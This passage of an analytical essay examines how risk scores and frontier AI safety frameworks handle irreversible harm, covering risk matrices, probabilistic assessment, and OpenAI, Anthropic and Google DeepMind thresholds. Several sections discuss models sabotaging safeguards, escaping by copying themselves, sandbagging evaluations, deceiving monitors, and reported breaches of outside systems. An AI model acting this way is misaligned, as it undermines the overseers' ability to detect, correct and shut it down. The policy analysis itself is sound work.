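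If the developer could repair most of the damage after a release, so that the flaw caused a loss of 8 instead of 80, releasing at once would be worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and waiting would be a mistake. The information is worth waiting for only because the loss is permanent. Expected value gives the right answer in both cases only if the assessor includes the option to wait and what people would do with the test results. Raising the severity score is a poor substitute for including them, because the score would be the same whether the tests took a year or could never work.

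### Scoring reversibility separately

Environmental assessors have tried the obvious repair, which is to score reversibility on its own scale. One method, in a document from Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, calculates the consequence of an impact as

C = (E + D + M + R) × N / 4

where E is extent, D duration, M magnitude, R reversibility and N the nature of the impact. The consequence and the probability of the impact then determine the environmental risk. The Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix, which *The rapid impact assessment* (1998) presents as a transparent record of assessors' judgements, also has separate criteria for permanence and reversibility, and the Council of Europe has a reversibility variable in its method for AI systems.

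Duration and reversibility overlap, since a harm that nobody can undo usually lasts a long time. Suppose assessors score each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and compare two harmful impacts of the same nature:

| | E | D | M | R | Average of all four | Average without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small permanent loss | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Severe temporary damage | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.67 |

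The small permanent loss has the larger consequence score when all four factors are included, but the smaller one when reversibility is left out. Including reversibility largely counts the same fact twice, because the permanent loss gets one top score for lasting forever and another for being impossible to undo.

Some long-lasting harms are reversible. A polluted river, for example, may stay polluted for decades although a clean-up is technically possible. Reversibility is useful for a planner to record because people could still change their minds, but a score from 1 to 5 can't show how much that flexibility is worth.

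Averaging also introduces an ordinal error. If an impact goes from fully reversible to irreversible, the average rises by one point whether the magnitude is 1 or 5. But permanence matters more when the annual loss is larger, because the total loss is roughly the annual loss multiplied by the number of years. Adding scores works on logarithmic scales, but verbal categories such as "local" and "regional" rarely form a logarithmic scale. Even if they did, the double counting would remain.

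Another method in Eskom's documents leaves reversibility out of the calculation. Assessors first determine the significance of an impact, then its probability and their confidence in the assessment, and finally its reversibility, which has its own table. This avoids both double counting and new ordinal errors. But reversibility then has no effect on the significance rating, so assessing it helps only if decision-makers read past that rating. That seems reasonable to expect with a short list of serious risks, but probably not with a list of several hundred.

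### Sorting risks by their most extreme feature

Another approach is to sort risks into types instead of giving each a single score. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes a scheme that the German Advisory Council on Global Change developed in the late 1990s from expert surveys and a review of how several countries assess risk. Besides damage and probability, its criteria include how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, and whether the risk is unfair or likely to cause conflict. Three more criteria concern time. Persistency is how long the damage lasts, reversibility is whether people can restore the earlier state, and the delay effect is the time between the triggering event and the damage.

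Klinke and Renn think that probability multiplied by damage works well for what they call normal risks, which scientists understand well and whose consequences are limited and reversible. Other risks go into one of six classes according to their extreme features. The classes have names from Greek mythology:

| Class | Main feature | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Great damage, very low probability | Nuclear power, dams | Science-based |
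| Cyclops | Great damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Science-based, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible changes | Environmental changes whose damage people discover only after they have spread | Precautionary |
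| Cassandra | Great damage, high probability, long delay | Climate change, loss of biodiversity | Building awareness and trust |
| Medusa | Public fear far above the experts' estimate | Electromagnetic fields | Building awareness and trust |

The risk class called Pandora's box covers permanent harms. A dangerous model with open weights would fit it well, since copies would spread before anyone could connect them with particular harms. Risks in this class warrant precaution even when nobody can estimate the damage, whereas a matrix would need an estimate to rate them.

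The scheme doesn't combine its criteria by adding or multiplying category numbers, so a risk that is both persistent and irreversible isn't counted twice. Someone still has to decide how long-lasting or widespread a harm must be to count as extreme, and risks near that boundary can end up in the wrong class.

But a single label per risk also loses information. The extinction of a species is irreversible, yet biodiversity loss is classed as Cassandra because people ignore it when the harm is delayed. Its permanence plays no part in the recommended strategy. The classes also don't rank the risks within them, so a regulator can't use them to decide which of two Pandora risks to deal with first.

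Irreversibility alone may not justify abandoning the formula for risks outside the normal area. As the arithmetic above shows, the formula can account for a permanent harm if people know its probability, annual damage and duration. It fails when they don't, and Klinke and Renn list high uncertainty as another mark of the difficult cases. *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation* (Kristensen, Aven and Ford, 2006) argues that a different understanding of risk would simplify the whole set of criteria, and offers an alternative set.

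Schemes designed for AI don't always include reversibility. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from one AI system or several, and whether it spreads beyond the people directly involved. Reversibility is not one of the seven, although the paper cites two earlier schemes that include it. The dimensions are meant for choosing safeguards, not ranking risks, which may explain the omission. But reversibility also affects the choice of safeguards, because plans to respond after a harm help little if the damage can't be repaired.

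### Severity bands for AI

In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace, analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors write out a scenario step by step and can estimate its likelihood by multiplying, for example, the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They then choose a severity band for the outcome and a likelihood band for the scenario, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

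The severity bands extend much further than those on most scales:

| Severity band | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

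The ratio between consecutive thresholds grows at each step, from 20 to about 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harms from AI can cascade from local incidents to global ones. The likelihood bands mostly go up in tenfold steps, from below one in ten million to above one in ten.

This scale ranks the two risks in the earlier example correctly, giving a 10 percent chance of 60 deaths a risk level of 5 and a 0.1 percent chance of 60 million deaths a 7. The conversion table also avoids multiplying ordinal numbers. It rates rare catastrophes fairly high, with a globally catastrophic outcome getting a 6 even when its probability is between one in a hundred million and one in ten million.

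The top band mixes outcomes that people might recover from with outcomes they could not. Its examples include a third world war, widespread civilisational collapse and an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity. Societies might rebuild even after a war that killed 500 million people, but such a war gets the same severity as permanent disempowerment, which would be unrecoverable. A less serious problem is that the band has no stated upper limit. This matters little for deaths alone, because the world's population is only about 16 times the band's lower threshold, which makes the band narrower than the one below it.

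The bands also cover money, jobs, the environment, the economy, geopolitics and social order, but the scale has no row for reversibility or recovery time. The scale avoids double counting because its rows are rough equivalents, not points to add together, and partly because it hardly counts duration. In the row for jobs, for instance, most bands refer to people out of work "for a year or more", which covers both a recession and a permanent loss of employment.

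The risk levels are also capped at 9. An extreme outcome reaches that level if its probability is above one in ten, and a globally catastrophic outcome reaches it if its probability is above one in a hundred. Level 9 therefore covers everything from about 350,000 expected deaths to the death of everyone alive, a range of more than 20,000 to one. Anyone comparing two risks at that level has to use the underlying estimates.

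Scores can also miss irreversible harms that develop slowly, because assessors estimate the probability that a harm occurs within a fixed period, such as one year or five. A gradual loss of control that became irreversible in the sixth year would fall outside a five-year assessment, even if decisions in the first year had made it unavoidable. A longer period would cover more slow harms, but the estimates would be less reliable.

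For each group of related risks, the summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that low ratings don't dilute a high one. This is a sensible way to draw attention to the worst scenario, but it hides how risk adds up across scenarios. Suppose ten independent scenarios each have a 0.5 percent chance of a globally catastrophic outcome. Each is rated level 8, so the summary reports level 8. The chance that at least one of them leads to such an outcome is about 4.9 percent, which would be level 9. A separate output lists the number of scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice the problem and recalculate the risk.

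The method already has most of what it needs to record permanence. For each scenario, assessors could add a step that estimates the probability that society never recovers if the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of being unrecoverable, the scenario splits into a recoverable outcome at 0.09 percent and an unrecoverable one at 0.01 percent. The two probabilities add up to the original, so nothing is counted twice. Wisakanto and colleagues already let assessors give one scenario several combinations of severity and likelihood. The split would change the ranking only if the scale gained a seventh band for unrecoverable outcomes, and someone would have to decide how much worse that band is than the sixth.

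### Where the estimates come from

All of these repairs need estimates of severity and likelihood that may not exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that historical data are sparse or absent for many low-probability, high-severity risks, and that loss of control is one of the hardest cases. Experts may have to supply the estimates through structured interviews or surveys, but researchers have done little work on when such judgements are appropriate for advanced AI and how far to trust them.

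Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores compress uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money. They found little research on risk measures for advanced AI, and some of the documents they reviewed mention scores with little or no explanation of how they were derived. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly even on a rough verbal scale.

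The 2026 paper lists three open problems at this stage: making risk models comprehensive enough to capture how risks interact, combining evidence from very different sources, such as capability tests and incident reports, and presenting the results so that decision-makers can use them and still see how uncertain they are. Permanence makes each of these harder, though the paper doesn't list it as a separate problem. A model of an unrecoverable harm has to cover what happens after the disaster as well as before it. Incident reports can't show how often societies fail to recover from a global catastrophe caused by AI, because none has happened.

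A company that adds a recovery step to its assessment is therefore adding the number it knows least about. If experts agree on the probability of a catastrophe but put the chance of never recovering from it anywhere between 1 and 50 percent, their estimates of the probability of an unrecoverable outcome will vary fiftyfold. Leaving the step out doesn't remove that uncertainty. An assessor who puts recoverable and unrecoverable disasters in the same band is in effect assuming that the difference between them doesn't matter, without stating an estimate that others could dispute.

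## Which harms company frameworks track

A company chooses which harms to assess before anyone estimates their probability or death toll. If a harm isn't on the list, no threshold triggers safeguards against it, even if it would be permanent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, choose in different ways. OpenAI has published criteria for which harms to include, one of which concerns harms that nobody can remedy. Anthropic uses the word "irreversibly" in one of its thresholds. Google DeepMind starts from severity and sorts harms into "significant" and "severe".

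### OpenAI's five tests

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
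4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria. Three capabilities met them: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research (AI self-improvement). OpenAI put five others on a second list, called "research categories", for which it studies the threat and develops ways to measure it.

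The only harms that fail the fifth test are slow ones that people could still repair. A fast harm passes even if it is fully repairable. For example, a cyberattack might shut down payment systems for two weeks and cost $300 billion before the banks restore everything from backups. The attack would pass because its effects are immediate, although little trace of it may remain a year later.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, gives five criteria for identifying capabilities that the company should prepare for in advance. A risk meets one of these criteria if the harm would strike at once or if nobody could remedy it. Accepting either condition makes sense if the purpose is to find harms that a company cannot deal with after the event. But a risk can then meet the criterion without being permanent, and the framework doesn't record which condition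 the risk met.

The test also does not distinguish irreversible harms from unrecoverable ones. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would pass, and so would human extinction. Both would also meet the severity test, which sets a minimum but does not grade harms above it.

The safeguards OpenAI requires for a tracked capability depend on its level. A "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. A "Critical" capability opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development too. The levels therefore differ in whether the route to harm is new. Harm from a new route may well be harder to recover from, since nobody has practised responding to it, but that isn't part of the definition.

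Of its three categories, OpenAI describes AI self-improvement as "potentially irremediable", because capabilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to track. Yet at the High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for self-improvement, while biological and cyber capabilities also require safeguards against misuse before external release. The requirements are lighter because OpenAI treats High self-improvement capability as an early milestone, at which the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the Critical level in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

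### Slow harms that are hard to measure

A slow, permanent harm passes the fifth test but can easily fail one of the others. In the earlier example, a society hands decisions to AI systems in many small steps and later finds that it cannot take them back. That result is irremediable, but evaluators test models, and it is hard to think of a model test whose score would closely track how dependent a whole society has become. The severity test counts deaths, injuries and dollars, and people could lose control of their institutions without a large number of any of these. Since a risk has to pass all five tests, extreme permanence cannot make up for a failure on measurability.

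OpenAI's research categories include autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. Harm caused by a model that nobody can shut down would be a strong candidate for "irremediable". OpenAI left this ability off the tracked list because its threat models were not yet mature enough, but said the ability could qualify later.

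Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in the research categories, although a nuclear explosion would clearly be severe and immediate. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so outsiders cannot fully study the risk, and that would-be builders face physical barriers such as access to fissile material. The physical barriers affect how likely the harm is, but classification limits what OpenAI can find out, and would do so equally if the harm were likely.

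The measurability test is defensible because a capability threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. But OpenAI's research categories include a way to act without a good measurement. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), OpenAI can assume a conservative upper bound on its true ability. A company could treat a hard-to-measure permanent harm similarly, by applying safeguards until it had evidence that the danger was low. Doing this for every imaginable harm would be expensive, so the company would still need some test of plausibility.

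### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a category. Its Critical level was the ability to produce content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and did not make persuasion a research category.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion from its framework because many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and because the framework covers only risks that meet specific criteria for severe harm, which persuasion does not. The company now relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), on restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. It also supports industry and state efforts to label where content comes from.

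OpenAI didn't specify which of the five tests persuasion failed, but its reference to severe harm suggests the third. If AI-written propaganda swung an election, it might kill nobody, and economists would struggle to estimate the damage in money. Persuasion may also have failed the measurability test. Researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but the result is only indirect evidence of whether a political system would break down. The "net new" test is less of an obstacle, even though propaganda is old, because the definition includes cost, and it is new to be able to give every voter a patient, personalised argument for almost no money.

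Whether persuasion passes the fifth test depends on how strong it is. Influence campaigns usually work slowly, so they pass only if the damage is irremediable. The damage from ordinary propaganda can often be repaired, since journalists can expose the campaign and voters can choose differently next time. But a model at the old Critical level could also turn people against whoever was trying to correct the damage, which could make it permanent. OpenAI's decision to remove the whole category is therefore reasonable for ordinary propaganda but much less so for persuasion at the Critical level.

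The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the argument. Its response called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a research category. A model's opinion isn't strong evidence, but the suggestion is sensible because the research categories exist for capabilities that fail the tests but could still contribute to severe harm.

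OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. But the Preparedness Framework still has no level of persuasive ability that would require safeguards before a release.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment.

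OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its April 2025 framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 tests seem to remain in force. OpenAI linked to that framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, when it made Astra the first model to be rated Critical. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, the company said it was still "working on a framework" for the safety arguments it wants before large training runs.

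The plans OpenAI described in August are mostly about when safeguards apply. Their timing matters for irreversible harm because a model that escapes during training can do permanent damage before anyone decides whether to release it. But the August post doesn't mention the five tests or persuasion, so there is no sign yet that the rewrite will change which harms OpenAI tracks.

The Hugging Face incident also bears on the measurability test, because it shows that a company may not recognise a danger in time even when it can measure the capability. Cybersecurity was already a tracked category with its own evaluations, but OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

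### Anthropic's threshold for lost safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no equivalent list of entry tests. The company must explain in its periodic risk reports how it chose which threats to assess, and the policy requires at least four. These are the thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December, lists no newer version.

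Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. As in version 2.2, a model meets the first, for existing kinds of weapon, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, but this threshold no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. A model meets the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, and the potential harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That means millions of deaths, whereas OpenAI's threshold is thousands.

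The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. A system meets it if its sabotage could plausibly result in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how engineers train its successors or tamper with the evidence they use to judge safety.

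Sabotaging a safeguard makes the future disaster it would have prevented more likely, even if the sabotage itself kills nobody. Someone rating the sabotage by its immediate damage would put it near the bottom of any severity scale.

The word "irreversibly" matters in the definition because the harm from sabotage can depend mostly on how long it goes uncorrected. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year and sabotage raises it to 0.3 percent. If the higher rate lasts, the chance of a catastrophe within a century rises from about 10 percent to 26 percent. If engineers find and undo the sabotage after five years, that chance rises by less than one percentage point, so almost all of the harm in the first case comes from the sabotage going uncorrected.

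Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. The word "irreversible" usually describes harm that can't be undone even if people notice it, such as the melting of an ice sheet. Engineers who discover a hidden flaw in a model can often retrain or withdraw it, so on Anthropic's view, monitoring can turn an irreversible harm into a reversible one. This is useful to a safety team, which can improve its monitoring much more easily than it can repair the damage from a catastrophe.

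The gloss is qualified with "generally" and doesn't hold in every case. If a model sent its own parameters to outside servers, the company might notice within minutes and still be unable to get every copy back. Unnoticed sabotage also produces no incident reports, so a company could have a clean record because nothing happened or because it missed everything that did. Anthropic therefore looks for other kinds of evidence, such as tests of whether models can carry out sabotage unnoticed and whether they tend to deceive their users.

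Losing a safeguard matters only because it raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so an assessor who counted it as a harm and added it to the expected loss from that catastrophe could be double counting. Anthropic avoids this problem because its threshold triggers precautions rather than adding to a total. But it doesn't define "substantially". A rise in the annual odds of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.11 percent probably isn't substantial and a rise to 1 percent probably is, but there is a lot of room for argument in between.

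The fourth threshold is automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic currently assesses only AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to plausibly double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Anthropic counts both observed and expected doublings.

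In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to its share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day before that decision, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. Forecasts can be wrong, but they suit irreversible harms because observed evidence may come too late.

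A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement in either of two ways. The forward-looking criterion is a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is a generation of model improvement achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. That is a long time to wait for confirmation if the acceleration is as dangerous as OpenAI suggests.

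All four thresholds are part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following on its own. For the sabotage threshold, the company itself plans to publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee it.

### Google DeepMind and the wording compared

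Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company searches broadly for risks and analyses their characteristics to decide which could be significant or severe. It then concentrates on the areas where early research suggests such risks are most likely to arise, and identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm in each. A "critical capability level" is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant risks, with proportionately lighter treatment.

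Like a risk matrix, Google DeepMind's process uses likelihood and severity. The step that selects risk areas has no equivalent of OpenAI's fifth test, so a slow and repairable harm can qualify if it is severe enough. One of the selected areas is harmful manipulation, where someone misuses a highly manipulative model in ways that could reasonably cause large-scale harm. OpenAI stopped tracking much the same danger. The companies' selection rules could explain this difference without either company having misjudged the facts.

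Google DeepMind also describes a harm similar to Anthropic's idea of a lost safeguard. It tracks models' ability to do AI research because, without proper management, that ability might reduce society's overall capacity to manage AI risks. As with sabotage, the damage is to people's ability to prevent or correct other harms. But DeepMind's description covers temporary as well as permanent reductions, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires the higher odds to be irreversible.

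| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Existing and new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
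| Wording of severity | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic", for example existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | "Significant" for the lower capability levels, "severe" for the higher ones |
| Wording closest to permanence | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | "Irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe | A reduction in society's ability to manage AI risks |
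| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | No threshold of its own | Tracked |

The wording matters most for harms that do not kill anyone at first. Suppose a model secretly plants a weakness in the code meant to keep its successors under control. Anthropic's third threshold fits this case almost exactly. OpenAI would put it under "undermining safeguards", a research category. It would have to show that its safeguards could withstand the behaviour only if the model had already reached High or Critical in a tracked category. A model that was good at sabotage would therefore not trigger that requirement unless it was also dangerous in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. These abilities probably overlap in practice, since subtly sabotaging software takes many of the same skills as hacking, but the entry tests do not guarantee that they will.

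## How companies decide that a remaining risk is acceptable

A capability threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough. The company still has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough to go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules for this decision, and neither company's rules include a general test of whether people could undo the remaining harm. Anthropic does consider permanence when arguing that its risks are low, and OpenAI now considers it in how it runs its training.

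### Scale and probability at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It operates alongside the Preparedness Framework and has a lower bar for severe harm. For example, it covers a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

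Under this framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and tests which risk tier a model has reached. It then judges the risk that remains after safeguards by the "scale and probability of harm". If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards have reduced it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its justification and any foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it.

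A risk matrix has two axes, scale and probability. Assessors could count permanence as part of scale by including every later year of a loss, but OpenAI doesn't define scale or give a figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could last an hour or forever. The tiers for loss of control measure how autonomous and deceptive the model is, so they don't distinguish a temporary loss of control from a permanent one.

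OpenAI is more cautious about uncertainty. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence, and it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The right amount of caution depends on whether a mistake can be repaired. Suppose extra safeguards cause a delay that loses 1 unit of value but would prevent the whole loss from a dangerous model. If that loss is 20 units because engineers can repair most of the damage, the safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent. If the damage is permanent and the loss is 500 units, they are worthwhile above 0.2 percent. OpenAI applies the same rule to both cases, but "cannot rule out" is strict enough for permanent damage.

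### Expected harm at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each one covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In August 2026 the company set out its case on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend, as an estimate of expected catastrophic harm. As thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the estimate for each type of misalignment is a product of three terms:

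expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

If a type of misalignment has a 5 percent chance of occurring, would cause a loss of 1,000, and safeguards would prevent 90 percent of that loss, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5. Anthropic mostly argues for verbal ratings of these three factors, such as "low", instead of numbers. thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it helps much, since nobody knows how to measure the factors.

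The last term is especially hard to estimate for misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if they did. thezvi disagrees with the second claim, arguing that misalignment that widespread would already have got past the company's tests and monitoring, which would be a reason to trust those defences less to contain it.

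Permanence can also affect the middle term. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raises the odds of a later global catastrophe by half, the sabotage's expected harm is about half that of the catastrophe risk itself. As with the company's sabotage threshold, the expected harm is that high only if the odds stay raised.

### When detection comes too late

In the August report, Anthropic gave separate arguments that it would probably contain reversible threats and irreversible ones. For most reversible threats from models used inside the company, it argued that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors its models, that monitoring would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then be able to limit the harm.

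Suppose monitoring has only a 30 percent chance of catching each attempt. After ten independent attempts, the chance that it has caught at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A fairly poor monitor is good enough if engineers can then find and repair the damage from the attempts it missed.

For an irreversible threat, they have to catch the model before it first succeeds. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and that monitoring catches 30 percent of the failures, after which engineers shut the model down. On any attempt, the probability of permanent harm is then 0.05 and the probability of stopping the model in time is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If the attempts continue until one of these happens, the chance of permanent harm is

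0.05 / (0.05 + 0.285)

or about 15 percent. Catching every failed attempt would still leave a 5 percent chance, because the first attempt might succeed. To get below that, the company has to make success itself less likely, for example by restricting what the model can reach or blocking dangerous actions before they take effect.

Anthropic's argument about irreversible threats focuses on two broad possibilities, that a model could copy itself outside the company's control or keep running inside the company without authorisation. Anthropic concluded that it would probably stop either before it caused catastrophic harm. thezvi is not convinced that this holds for a model that has already escaped, and wants better arguments that Anthropic could reliably prevent future escapes.

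Both calculations also assume that monitoring misses attempts at random. If the misses follow a pattern, a model might fail to trigger the monitor ten times in a row for the same reason. Anthropic's record gives some grounds for concern, because the company did not discover three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems until OpenAI's problems prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs. The office of US congressman Greg Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no others.

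### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but was less sure of them. Adding a margin for doubt is reasonable when a wrong rating could lead to permanent harm, though thezvi was inclined to go further and call the risk "medium".

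These words have no numerical definitions, so an outsider can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. They are also easy to mix up. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and safety, originally gave alignment risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in June. Neither word marks a limit the company had set beforehand. Anthropic called an earlier pilot a "risk report" to make clear that it was not arguing that it had achieved a specific, predetermined level of risk.

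Numerical estimates might not have given a clear answer. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group would try to make one, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.0005 percent for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.2 percent, 400 times as much. thezvi thinks even the high figures are too low, partly because they seem to underestimate accidents. Anthropic did consider whether humanity could survive the worst case, and judged extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

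A rating of residual risk can also be wrong because a safeguard isn't working. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in that protection from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access. In its February report, Anthropic counted the classifiers among its safeguards and rated the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It changed that rating to "low" in August. Anthropic cannot take back any information that a model has already given someone by turning the classifiers back on.

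Outside reviewers might find such errors earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered the part of the February report on automated research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one, but according to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report.

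The timing of these reviews suits reversible harms better than permanent ones. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which may cover models that people have been using for months. If the reviewers find a weak safeguard, the company can then strengthen it, but a review meant to prevent permanent harm would have to come before the model goes into use.

### Benefits, competitors and marginal risk

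After assessing the risks, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify them. In February it concluded that its AI development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier let it do potentially beneficial things, and it reached the same conclusion in August. The benefits it listed included delaying the general release of a powerful model, supporting safety laws, researching how to align models, and publishing information about risks. thezvi gives the company some credit for these but points out that it cannot judge its own case objectively.

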